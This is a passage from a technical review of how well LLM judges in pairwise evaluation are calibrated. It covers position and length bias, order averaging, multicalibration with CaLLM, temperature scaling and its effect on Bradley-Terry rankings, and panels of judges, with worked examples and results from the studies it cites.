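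The published scores are about half of what the formula gives. For GPT-4.1 at the normal margin, the formula gives 15.1 and the paper reports 7.55. This difference doesn't affect comparisons between judges, but the paper also gives the top score of 17.52 to Qwen3-235B in one table and to DeepSeek-R1 in another.

As written, the TH-Score formula also lowers a judge's score for errors made with confidence below 10%, even though a calibrated judge should nearly always be wrong at that level. This doesn't affect confidences taken from token probabilities in a two-way choice, which can't fall below 50%.

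A more serious problem is that the score can fail to penalise overconfidence. Judge Y, from the earlier example, gives every verdict a confidence of 98% and is right 75% of the time. All of its verdicts count, so its TH-Score is (exp(0.25) − 1) × 100 = 28.4. For Judge Z, only the half with a confidence of 1.0 counts, so its score is (exp(0.45) − 1) × 50 = 28.4. The two judges get the same score, but a user who accepts their high-confidence verdicts would get 25% errors from Judge Y and 5% from Judge Z.

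## Presentation order and other biases as sources of miscalibration

A judge can be confidently wrong because it responds to something other than the quality of the answers. The order of the answers is the easiest such influence to test, because a tester can swap them and run the comparison again without labels. Averaging the two results removes part of the judge's overconfidence. Swapping can't reveal a preference for long answers, for answers from the judge's own model family or for answers in English, because those features stay the same in either order.

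### Position bias as a change in probability

A judge has position bias if its probability that an answer is better depends on whether that answer appears first or second. Fathullah and Gales write the absence of this bias as *p_ij* = 1 − *p_ji*, where *p_ij* is the judge's probability that answer *i*, shown first, is better than answer *j*.

Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.25 when A comes second. It picks A with confidence 0.95 in one order and B with confidence 0.75 in the other, so it picks whichever answer comes first. The first position's average probability over the two orders is (0.95 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.85. An unbiased judge would average 0.5, so the bias on this pair is 0.35.

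Judges often contradict themselves when the order of a pair is reversed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The share of pairs on which a judge chose the same position both times, and so contradicted itself, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would give 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

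The favoured position varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined SummEval pairs on which a judge's answers changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of them, and whichever came first for only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker position preference.

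A judge can have no average position bias and still change its verdict when the order of the options is swapped. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from political science studies. JEV favoured the second statement by 0.036 in one study and had a bias of only 0.003 in another, yet in both studies swapping the order reversed its verdict on almost 9% of pairs. Randomness explains little of this, because repeating identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases. The order seems to have favoured the first statement in some pairs and the second in others, so the effects cancelled in the average.

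### How order averaging lowers confidence

Order averaging takes the mean of the two probabilities for the same answer:

*p̄* = ½ × (*p* when the answer comes first + *p* when it comes second)

For the example pair, *p̄* = (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60. The verdict is A, with confidence 0.60 instead of 0.95 or 0.75.

When both orders produce the same verdict, the new confidence is just the average of the two old ones. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.85 in the same answer become 0.90. When the verdicts contradict each other, the new confidence is

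0.5 + ½ × |*c*₁ − *c*₂|

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the confidences in the two orders. Compared with the average of *c*₁ and *c*₂, this is a drop equal to the smaller of the two minus 0.5. In the example, the drop is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Order averaging therefore lowers confidence most when the judge is very sure of both contradictory verdicts.

A judge's confidence most needs to fall on pairs where swapping the order of the responses changes which one it prefers. Exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so the judge's accuracy over the two orders is 50% however confident it was.

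Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that judges are usually very confident even when their choice depends on presentation order. They showed four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters pairs of passages, in both orders, and asked which passage was more relevant to a search query. Human assessors had rated one passage in each pair higher. The models chose different passages in the two orders on 24 to 45% of pairs, and in about 75% of those cases their confidence exceeded 0.95 both times.

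Pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped can account for much of its overconfidence. The judge is right in only one of the two orders, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%. If they make up 35% of all pairs, and the judge's confidence is above 0.95 in both orders on three-quarters of them, they add at least 0.35 × 0.75 × 0.45, or about 12 percentage points, to the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Averaging over the two orders would reduce the judge's confidence on those high-confidence pairs to below 0.525.

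Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence isn't a useful sign of reliability. Their figures support this for a single order. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, average confidence was 0.97 to 0.99 when the judge was right and 0.95 to 0.98 when it was wrong. But those consistent verdicts were right 85 to 93% of the time, so comparing the two orders provided useful information that neither confidence figure contained.

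#### Modelling the bias instead

Fathullah and Gales also describe an alternative that needs only one order per pair. They add a "home advantage" to the ranking model, a constant Δ that shifts the score difference between the two texts:

P(*i* beats *j* when *i* comes first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s_i* − *s_j* − Δ)))

They estimate Δ together with the scores. This assumes that position shifts every comparison by the same amount. That assumption would not have held for JEV, whose bias depended on the question.

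The two methods can give different confidence for the same pair. In log-odds, the example judge's preference for A is 2.94 when A comes first and −1.10 when it comes second. If position adds a constant in one order and subtracts it in the other, the preference without the bias is the midpoint, 0.92, which corresponds to a probability of 0.72. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.60. Order averaging can therefore make a judge underconfident if its bias is a constant shift in log-odds. *OSCAR* (2026), which fits separate effects for position, answer length and model family for each judge, makes the related point that leaving position out of the model can make a judge seem less sensitive to quality than it is.

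### The effect on calibration error

Order averaging roughly halved Flan-T5's ECE on three of the four SummEval qualities and lowered it by 71% on coherence:

| Flan-T5 3B | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders treated separately | 9.80% | 3.77% | 9.87% | 11.86% |
| Averaged over both orders | 2.83% | 1.82% | 4.84% | 6.20% |

The new error for consistency is about what a perfectly calibrated judge would get by chance, given how much the SummEval comparisons overlap. The errors for fluency and relevance are still well above that level, and removing them requires a further correction such as temperature scaling.

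Badshah and colleagues compared three ways to get confidence scores from Qwen2.5-Instruct. The first was the token probability from one randomly chosen presentation order. The second used only the verdicts and checked whether they agreed across the two orders. In a simple version, confidence is 1.0 if the verdicts match and 0.5 if they don't. The third was the probability averaged over both orders. Each cell gives the ECE for these three methods in turn.

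| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.9%, 19.3%, 14.3% | 21.0%, 15.2%, 10.4% | 21.8%, 17.1%, 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.4%, 20.4%, 17.4% | 14.0%, 11.3%, 10.3% | 20.7%, 17.7%, 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19.8%, 18.3%, 17.2% | 10.7%, 9.0%, 7.1% | 20.1%, 17.4%, 15.1% |

Order-averaged probability had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC in all nine cases. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Agreement never had a higher AUROC than a single order, probably because it gives every consistent pair the same confidence. For the 14-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.704 for a single order, 0.679 for agreement and 0.777 for order-averaged probability.

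Part of the improvement in ECE comes from better verdicts. When the verdicts from the two orders differ, averaging picks the more confident one, which can change the final verdict. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.7% to 80.7%, which could explain almost half of the fall in ECE. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose only from 73.1% to 73.8%, so most of the fall in ECE from 23.9% to 14.3% must come from lower confidence. On JudgeBench, the same judge's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.2%, although its ECE almost halved, from 33.5% to 17.4%.

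Order averaging helped the largest judge least on MT-Bench. If the judges were overconfident throughout, averaging lowered mean confidence by about 9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model but only 2.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger judge's verdicts probably changed less often when the order was swapped, which left fewer pairs for averaging to correct. Most of its remaining errors were confident mistakes that it made in both orders.

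Order averaging can also make discrimination slightly worse. For Skywork-Critic, the judge fine-tuned for pairwise comparison, it improved ECE on all three benchmarks but reduced AUROC from 0.816 to 0.795 on RewardBench and from 0.711 to 0.703 on Chatbot Arena.

Averaging over both presentation orders doubles the number of judge calls per comparison. Rankings may then need fewer comparisons, because each one is more informative. In Fathullah and Gales's test, Flan-T5 needed about 28 single-order comparisons per article, or about 20 order-averaged ones, to reach 90% of its full correlation on coherence. If each order-averaged comparison counts as one, those 20 take about 40 judge calls, so single-order comparisons still required fewer calls.

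### How a folded diagram hides position bias

A folded diagram, which uses only the confidence in the verdict, can hide position bias completely. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs:

| Pairs | Probability for the first answer | First answer is better | Verdict | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 80 | First answer | 80 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | Second answer | 100 |

The judge has a confidence of 0.9 in each of its 200 verdicts, and 180 are right. In a folded diagram, all the comparisons form one point at 90% confidence and 90% accuracy, so the ECE is 0.

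The unfolded diagram plots the judge's probability that the first answer is better, and it has two points. When that probability is 0.9, the first answer is better 80% of the time, and when it is 0.1, the first answer is never better. Both points are 10 percentage points below the diagonal, so the judge overrates the first answer in both cases and the unfolded ECE is 10%.

Verdicts for the first answer are wrong 20% of the time and verdicts for the second are never wrong, but filtering by a confidence threshold would keep or discard both kinds alike. A developer who always puts a new model's answer first would calculate an average win probability of 50% for it, even though its answers were better in only 40% of the pairs.

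Randomising the order stops the bias from consistently favouring one model, but it doesn't correct the confidence of any single verdict. The single-order results for Qwen2.5 came from randomised orders and still had high calibration errors.

### Opposite errors in different groups

The same cancellation can happen between any two groups of comparisons. Suppose a judge gives 900 verdicts, all with a confidence of 85%, and tends to overrate long answers:

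| Verdict | Comparisons | Right verdicts | Accuracy | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the longer answer | 600 | 480 | 80% | 5 points too high |
| Prefers the shorter answer | 300 | 285 | 95% | 10 points too low |
| All | 900 | 765 | 85% | 0 |

The pooled ECE is 0. Averaging over both orders wouldn't change anything if the judge prefers the same answer in both, because the longer answer is still longer after a swap.

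Pooled calibration also depends on the mix of groups. If the developer starts testing a wordier model and 90% of the verdicts favour the longer answer, accuracy falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5%. The judge is now overconfident by 3.5 points, although it behaves as before within each group.

A judge that favours its own model family can show the same pattern, being overconfident when it picks an answer from that family and underconfident when it picks the other answer. A tester can check for this by drawing a separate reliability diagram for comparisons in which exactly one answer comes from the judge's family.

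Language is another possible grouping. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. The judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some were close to chance. When only one answer was in English, most judges favoured it, in that they were more accurate when it was the correct one.

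Zhou and colleagues also used token probabilities to measure how strongly a judge preferred one answer, but they didn't compare those probabilities with its accuracy, so their results don't show how well calibrated the judges were in each language. A judge stays calibrated only if its confidence falls along with its accuracy. If its accuracy fell to 50% in Yoruba while its confidence stayed at 80%, it would be overconfident by 30 points in that language, but this would barely change the overall calibration error on a test set with few Yoruba questions.

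### Multicalibration

A judge is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies it to pairwise judges by treating each bias as a calibration error in some group. For a group *g* and a range of probabilities *I*, the error is

| average of (*y* − *p*) over comparisons in *g* with *p* in *I* |

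where *p* is the judge's probability for the first answer and *y* is 1 if people preferred that answer and 0 otherwise. The bias for the group is the largest such error over all the ranges.

Groups can overlap. If the first answer in a pair is longer, comes from the judge's own model family and is in English, the pair belongs to three groups. A tester can't simply recalibrate the groups one after another, because correcting the group with longer answers may worsen calibration in the same-family group.

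Multicalibration methods deal with this by repeating the corrections. They look for a group and probability range with a large average error *d*, add *d* to all the probabilities there, and search again. Each correction lowers the average squared error within that set of comparisons by *d*². Since squared error can't fall below zero, the process stops after a limited number of sizeable corrections.

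The formal guarantee is weaker for small groups. It limits the average error multiplied by the group's share of the data, so a group with 1% of the comparisons can have a much larger error than one with 50%. A small group also has fewer labels for estimating the error.

#### How CaLLM finds the groups

CaLLM, the method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, corrects miscalibration without needing a list of biases. The judge sees each pair once and states its probability that the first answer is better. A language model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and reduces the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. It passes these and the judge's probability to an existing program, MCGrad, which uses labelled comparisons to find groups where the judge is miscalibrated and correct its probabilities there.

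The researchers tested this on RewardBench (about 3,000 pairs), MT-Bench (709), PKU-SafeRLHF (73,900) and two sets of user votes, ArenaExpl (53,800) and PPE (10,200). The main judge was Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, which also supplied the embeddings. They used five-fold cross-validation on each dataset and kept all comparisons with the same prompt in the same fold.

Their error measure is the largest Kuiper statistic of any group, after adjusting for group size, so these percentages are not comparable with ECE. The table compares the judge's raw probabilities with order averaging, temperature scaling and CaLLM. Temperature scaling also uses labels, but it applies the same correction to every comparison.

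| Dataset and bias | Raw | Order averaging | Temperature scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, position | 12.3% | 7.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, length | 22.5% | 19.3% | 19.8% | 5.6% |
| ArenaExpl, position | 16.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| ArenaExpl, length | 16.2% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| PPE, position | 15.0% | 9.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| PPE, length | 16.1% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 7.5% |
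| RewardBench, position | 7.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| RewardBench, length | 13.1% | 10.9% | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| MT-Bench, position | 15.9% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 13.4% |
| MT-Bench, length | 16.2% | 15.8% | 18.3% | 13.5% |

The clearest result is for length bias on PKU-SafeRLHF, where CaLLM removed three-quarters of the error, while order averaging and temperature scaling left most of it. Neither of these simpler methods can treat a verdict for a long answer differently from an equally confident verdict for a short one.

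CaLLM's advantage on position is smaller. On the three largest datasets, temperature scaling, which ignores position, reduced the position error more than order averaging did. Much of the raw error in the position groups must therefore have been general overconfidence. The identical raw errors for position and model family on ArenaExpl, both 16.1%, also suggest this. CaLLM lowered the model family error on that dataset to 2.6%, compared with 4.7% for temperature scaling.

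The MT-Bench results are weak evidence either way. Each test part has only about 140 pairs, and the differences between methods on position are within the reported standard errors. Even the raw judge's errors were too close to the level expected by chance to be strong evidence of miscalibration.

Adding indicators to CaLLM for the groups to check (position, length and family) reduced the errors further. The length error on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 5.6% to 2.8%. The position error on RewardBench fell from 6.9% to 4.7%, which is lower than with order averaging.

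With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, position bias was much larger. The position error on ArenaExpl was 41.0% for the raw probabilities, 10.4% after order averaging and 6.8% with CaLLM. Order averaging, which needs no labels, therefore achieved most of the improvement. On RewardBench, its position error was lower than CaLLM's, at 8.6% against 10.0%.

#### Changed verdicts

CaLLM can change a verdict by moving a probability across 0.5. If it lowers the probability that the first answer is better from 0.6 to 0.4, and 0.4 is the calibrated value, the old verdict is right in 40% of such cases and the new one in 60%, so accuracy on those comparisons rises by 20 points. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that overall accuracy must improve if these gains exceed the remaining calibration error.

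In the tests with Muse-Glimmer-30B, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. It rose from 63% to 69% on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench. Some of this gain may have little to do with removing bias. The embeddings contain information about the answers' content, and the labels record which answers people preferred, so MCGrad could also learn to predict preferences that the judge had missed.

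#### Biases that remain

CaLLM can correct an error only if the embeddings or the judge's probabilities contain some information about it. If two groups have the same embeddings and probabilities, CaLLM applies the same correction to both, and opposite errors in the two groups still cancel. However, it does not always need to identify the group. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the position groups could be predicted from CaLLM's inputs no better than by guessing, but CaLLM still lowered the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%.

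The method doesn't require the judge's own embeddings, so it can work with a commercial judge that returns only text. With embeddings from a separate 0.6-billion-parameter model, position and family errors were similar, but length errors were higher on all five datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the length error was 7.4% instead of 5.6%.

Multicalibration also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the annotators preferred long answers regardless of content, a judge with the same preference would look calibrated in every length group, and CaLLM would not correct it.

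## Temperature scaling and its effect on confidence and rankings

Temperature scaling adjusts all of a judge's probabilities with a single fitted number, *T*. If *p* is the judge's probability that the first answer is better, the scaled probability is

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, a *T* above 1 can remove most of its calibration error. Scaling never changes the verdict on a single pair, but it can change a ranking of several texts, even if the judge's verdicts never contradict each other.

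### Dividing the log-odds

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a probability, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by *T*. Log-odds are 0 when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. A probability of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, which *T* = 2 reduces to 1.47, a probability of 0.81. For token probabilities, the log-odds are the difference between the logits of the two labels, so *T* works just like a sampling temperature.

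Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so an answer with a probability above 0.5 stays above 0.5 and the verdict doesn't change. The order of the confidence scores also stays the same, so AUROC and the rejection curve don't change.

A tester fits *T* by trying different values on labelled comparisons and keeping the one with the lowest error. Guo and colleagues, who recommended temperature scaling for neural networks, minimise the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). Fathullah and Gales minimise ECE directly.

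The judge in the worked example of ECE was overconfident in all five bins, with an ECE of 13.9%. If every verdict in a bin has the bin's average confidence, a *T* of 2.5 gives:

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The ECE falls to 1.2%. The judge is still wrong in 30% of its comparisons, but its confidence now reflects that.

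Temperature scaling can't lower a probability of exactly 1, because its log-odds are infinite. Agreement confidence therefore stays at 1.0 for any *T* if all ten runs choose answer A. The tester has to lower such values slightly before scaling, and the scaled confidence depends on the size of that adjustment.

### Flan-T5 after scaling

Fathullah and Gales fitted a separate *T* for each of the four SummEval qualities. They did this for Flan-T5's single-order probabilities and again for its order-averaged ones:

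| ECE, Flan-T5 3B | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single order | 9.80% | 3.77% | 9.87% | 11.86% |
| Single order, scaled | 1.02% | 0.68% | 1.28% | 0.98% |
| Order-averaged | 2.83% | 1.82% | 4.84% | 6.20% |
| Order-averaged, scaled | 2.58% | 1.72% | 1.08% | 1.07% |

Scaling removed 82 to 92% of the error in the single-order probabilities. On three of the four qualities, scaling alone gave better calibration than scaling combined with order averaging. But order averaging needs no labels, and it can correct verdicts and improve discrimination, which scaling cannot do.

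After order averaging, temperature scaling barely helped on coherence or consistency. The averaged probabilities were probably too high at some levels and too low at others, because a larger *T* should have removed much of the remaining error if they had been too high at every level. Order averaging could cause this pattern, since it lowers confidence sharply on pairs where the two verdicts conflict and much less on other pairs. On consistency, the remaining error could also be due to chance.

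These are best-case results, because Fathullah and Gales fitted *T* on the same comparisons they used to measure the ECE. Most of the scaled errors are about 1%, but even a perfectly calibrated judge would get 2% by chance if the earlier estimate of how much the SummEval comparisons overlap is right. Either that estimate overstated the overlap, or fitting and measuring on the same data made the ECE too low. Fitting one parameter to 24,000 comparisons would normally cause little overfitting, but these comparisons come from only 100 articles, so there could be more.

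More seriously, the same *T* may not work on other data. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for example, was almost as confident on JudgeBench as on the much easier RewardBench. If every verdict had the highest average confidence that Badshah and colleagues' figures allow (99.0% on RewardBench and 96.7% on JudgeBench), lowering confidence to match accuracy (85.0% and 60.0%) would take a *T* of 2.6 on RewardBench and 8.3 on JudgeBench. With the RewardBench value, the judge's confidence on JudgeBench would still be 78%, 18 points above its accuracy.

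### Errors that one number can't repair

A judge can need a higher *T* at one confidence level than at another. The judge in the earlier example is right 70% of the time at 60% confidence and 80% of the time at 90% confidence, with equally many verdicts at each level. Correcting its confidence takes a *T* of 0.48 at the lower level and 1.58 at the upper. A *T* of 1.58 minimises ECE, but lowers it only from 10% to 6.8%. It also worsens the underconfidence at the lower level by reducing the confidence of those verdicts from 60% to 56%.

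Scaling also treats *p* and 1 − *p* alike, so it can't correct a preference for the first or second position. For the same reason, it can't correct opposite errors in different groups of comparisons, which multicalibration is designed to correct.

Temperature scaling cannot help where accuracy falls as confidence rises, because it keeps the verdicts in the same order of confidence. Fathullah and Gales found such a fall in accuracy among the most confident verdicts, and they conclude that ranking texts with LLM judges needs more advanced calibration methods.

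### The argument that rankings stay the same

Fathullah and Gales also argue that temperature scaling can't affect a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model that they use for ranking, the log-odds of a win are simply the difference between two scores:

log-odds that *i* beats *j* = *s_i* − *s_j*

Suppose a set of scores reproduces all the judge's probabilities, so that the log-odds that *i* beats *j* are *s_i* − *s_j*. Temperature scaling changes these log-odds to (*s_i* − *s_j*) / *T*, which is equivalent to dividing every score by *T*. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order, so scaling has "no impact at all on the predicted rankings".

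For example, suppose a judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.73 each, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. If it prefers A to C with probability 0.88, the log-odds are 2, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit all three comparisons. With *T* = 2, the probabilities become 0.62, 0.62 and 0.73, and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 fit them.

Even here, scaling lowers the ranking model's estimate of A's chance of beating C from 88% to 73%, which matters to anyone who reports win rates. Smaller margins could also change which pair Fathullah and Gales's method selects next, but they don't report running it with scaled probabilities.

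The argument assumes that one set of scores can reproduce every probability, a condition Qian and colleagues state explicitly. This requires the judge's log-odds for A over C to equal its log-odds for A over B plus those for B over C. A language model need not satisfy this, because it judges each pair separately.

### A ranking that changes with *T*

When the log-odds don't add up, no set of scores fits every comparison, and the model has to compromise. The soft Bradley-Terry model chooses the scores that maximise the sum over all comparisons of

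*p_ij* × ln P(*i* beats *j*) + (1 − *p_ij*) × ln P(*j* beats *i*)

where *p_ij* is the judge's probability and P is the model's. Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives, for every text *i*,

sum of *p_ij* over opponents = sum of P(*i* beats *j*) over opponents

The individual probabilities can differ, but their totals for each text must match. Fathullah and Gales' derivation instead sets the difference to zero for each comparison, which is possible only if the log-odds are additive across comparisons.

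If the judge has compared every pair, the totals alone determine the ranking. If *s_i* is greater than *s_k*, the model gives *i* a better chance than *k* against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against *k*. So *i* has the larger total on the right-hand side, and therefore also on the left.

Now suppose a judge compares three summaries, X, Y and Z:

| Comparison | Probability | Log-odds | Probability at *T* = 3 |
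|---|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.82 |
| Z beats X | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Z beats Y | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.64 |

The verdicts are consistent with a single ranking of Z, then X, then Y, but the log-odds are inconsistent. The first two rows imply log-odds of 5.0 for Z over Y, or a probability of 0.993, but the judge gives only 0.85.

The totals before and after scaling are:

| Summary | Total at *T* = 1 | Total at *T* = 3 |
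|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.45 | 0.53 + 0.64 = 1.17 |
| X | 0.99 + 0.40 = 1.39 | 0.82 + 0.47 = 1.29 |
| Y | 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16 | 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54 |

Z ranks first before scaling and X ranks first afterwards, although scaling changes none of the three verdicts. The judge's confidence in X's near-certain win over Y falls by 0.17, while its confidence in Z's less certain win over Y falls by 0.21. Its confidence in Z's narrow win over X also falls, which lowers Z's total and raises X's.

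The order changes once *T* passes about 1.2, well below the 2.5 that suited the judge in the worked example. Changing *T* moves the ranking between two rules. As *T* approaches 0, every probability approaches 0 or 1, so the totals count wins, and Z has two to X's one. When *T* is very large, the totals rank the summaries by their summed log-odds, and X leads by 4.19 to 2.14. Neither rule is right in general, because whether Z or X should come first depends on whether the judge's 0.99 is much better evidence than its 0.85.

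### Bare verdicts instead of probabilities

Qian and colleagues tested the small-*T* end of this range by ranking SummEval summaries from verdicts alone. If a judge's log-odds were additive, replacing its probabilities with verdicts would not change the ranking. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this replacement raised the rank correlation on coherence by 6.6 points (correlations multiplied by 100, as before), so this judge's log-odds are not additive.

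Averaged across the four qualities, correlation was higher with verdicts than with probabilities for six of eight small open judges. The largest gain was 2.9 points, for DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Probabilities were better for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, by less than half a point. On relevance, Qwen2.5-7B also had a higher correlation with probabilities (51.5) than with verdicts (50.0).

The result for coherence suggests a conflict between calibration and ranking. An overconfident judge needs a *T* above 1 to be calibrated, but here the ranking improved as *T* approached 0. Qian and colleagues don't report rankings for single judges with a fitted *T*, so it isn't known whether calibrating this judge would have worsened its ranking.

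They also found that the soft Bradley-Terry model usually ranked summaries better than each summary's average win probability did, which they attribute to the model's global ranking structure. But the judges compared every pair, so by the proof about totals, the model must rank summaries by their total win probabilities, just as the simpler method does. By its formula, the simpler method uses only the comparisons in which a summary comes first, while the model uses both orders. Order averaging, rather than the global ranking structure, therefore probably explains why the average correlation for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.1 to 45.3.

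#### Preference cycles

Qian and colleagues measure inconsistency by counting preference cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Judges with more cycles on coherence generally gained more from switching from probabilities to bare verdicts, though Mistral-7B had many cycles and did better with probabilities.

A low average rate of cycles can hide how many documents have them. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found average violation rates of 0.8 to 4.1% on SummEval, yet 33 to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle. An article's 16 summaries form 560 groups of three, so even a rare inconsistency has many chances to occur. Scaling can change a ranking even when there are no cycles, as in the example of X, Y and Z.

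Some of Qian and colleagues' cycle rates also seem to include position bias. They report an average rate of 44% for the engagingness of replies in Topical-Chat. Each conversation has six replies, which form 20 groups of three. If every pair has one winner, at most eight of those groups can be cycles, so the rate cannot exceed 40%. Their formula may use the probabilities before order averaging. A judge that favours the first position would then prefer A to B and also B to A, so one group of three could count as two cycles.

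### Several judges with different temperatures

When several judges compare the same texts, the soft Bradley-Terry model in effect averages their probabilities, so a judge with extreme probabilities has more influence than a cautious one. Suppose one judge prefers A to B with probability 0.95 and another prefers B with probability 0.80. The average probability for A is (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.575. If the first judge is overconfident and needs a *T* of 3, its probability for A falls to 0.73 and the average to 0.46, so the panel now prefers B. Scaling each judge with its own temperature can therefore change even the panel's verdict on a single pair.

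Qian and colleagues combined their eight judges in this way, with a *T* for each judge and each quality. As a comparison, they also developed a method that needs no labels. It adds one reliability parameter, *σ_k*, for each judge *k*:

log-odds that judge *k* prefers *i* to *j* = (*s_i* − *s_j*) / *σ_k*

The method fits the scores and the *σ* values together, using only the judges' probabilities. A judge gets a small *σ* if its probabilities follow the shared scores closely and strongly, and a large *σ* if they are erratic or always near 0.5. The fit weights judge *k*'s comparisons by 1/*σ_k*.

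The table gives rank correlations with human ratings:

| Dataset and quality | Plain average | Fitted *T* per judge | Reliability parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 53.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| SummEval, consistency | 47.9 | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| SummEval, fluency | 42.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| SummEval, relevance | 53.1 | 55.1 | 54.2 |
| Topical-Chat, coherence | 60.1 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Topical-Chat, continuity | 53.9 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
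| Topical-Chat, engagingness | 61.9 | 63.9 | 63.5 |
| Topical-Chat, naturalness | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.6 |

Fitted temperatures improved the ranking in four cases and worsened it in the other four. On average, they improved it by 0.8 points on SummEval and worsened it by 0.1 on Topical-Chat, even though Qian and colleagues fitted them to the human ratings in the test data. Calibrating each judge better therefore didn't reliably improve the ranking.

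The reliability parameter improved six of the eight rankings, with average gains of 1.1 points on SummEval and 1.3 on Topical-Chat. The significance tests compare it only with the average win probability, so it's uncertain whether it really beats the plain soft model. The values of 1/*σ* correlated with the judges' individual performance (0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat), and more strongly with freedom from cycles (0.90 and 0.93). Each correlation is based on only eight judges.

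On SummEval, the panel with reliability parameters barely beat its best member, Gemma-2-9B, with an average correlation of 50.5 compared with 50.4. On Topical-Chat, Gemma's bare verdicts reached 63.7, while the best panel method reached 60.2. But a user without labels wouldn't know in advance which judge to choose, and a panel gives some protection against choosing badly.

Qian and colleagues' method, which they describe as a form of unsupervised calibration, can give overconfident judges more weight. Suppose two judges give the same verdicts, but one's log-odds are three times as large on every pair. The model fits both perfectly by giving the more extreme judge a third of the other's *σ*, and so three times the weight. If that judge were overconfident, temperature scaling would instead shrink its log-odds. Without labels, the model can't distinguish justified from unjustified confidence.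 Qian and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the combined ranking may favour long answers if most judges consistently do.

#### The average of a panel can be underconfident

Fathullah and Gales suggest averaging several judges to reduce overconfidence. Averaging can go too far if the judges are already calibrated. Suppose two calibrated judges both prefer A with probability 0.80, their errors are independent, and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand. The probability that A is better is

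0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

The average of the two probabilities is still 0.80, which is 14 points too low. The panel would need a *T* of 0.5, although neither judge needs scaling individually. Real judges share many errors, so the right probability usually lies between 0.80 and 0.94. A tester should therefore calibrate the panel's combined probability, even if each judge is already calibrated.

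### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling adds a constant to temperature scaling:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

Platt scaling with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T* is the same as temperature scaling. The constant *b* can correct a general preference for the first position, provided the tester applies the formula to the probability for the first answer rather than to the confidence. It can also change verdicts. For example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, a probability of 0.60 for the first answer becomes 0.43.

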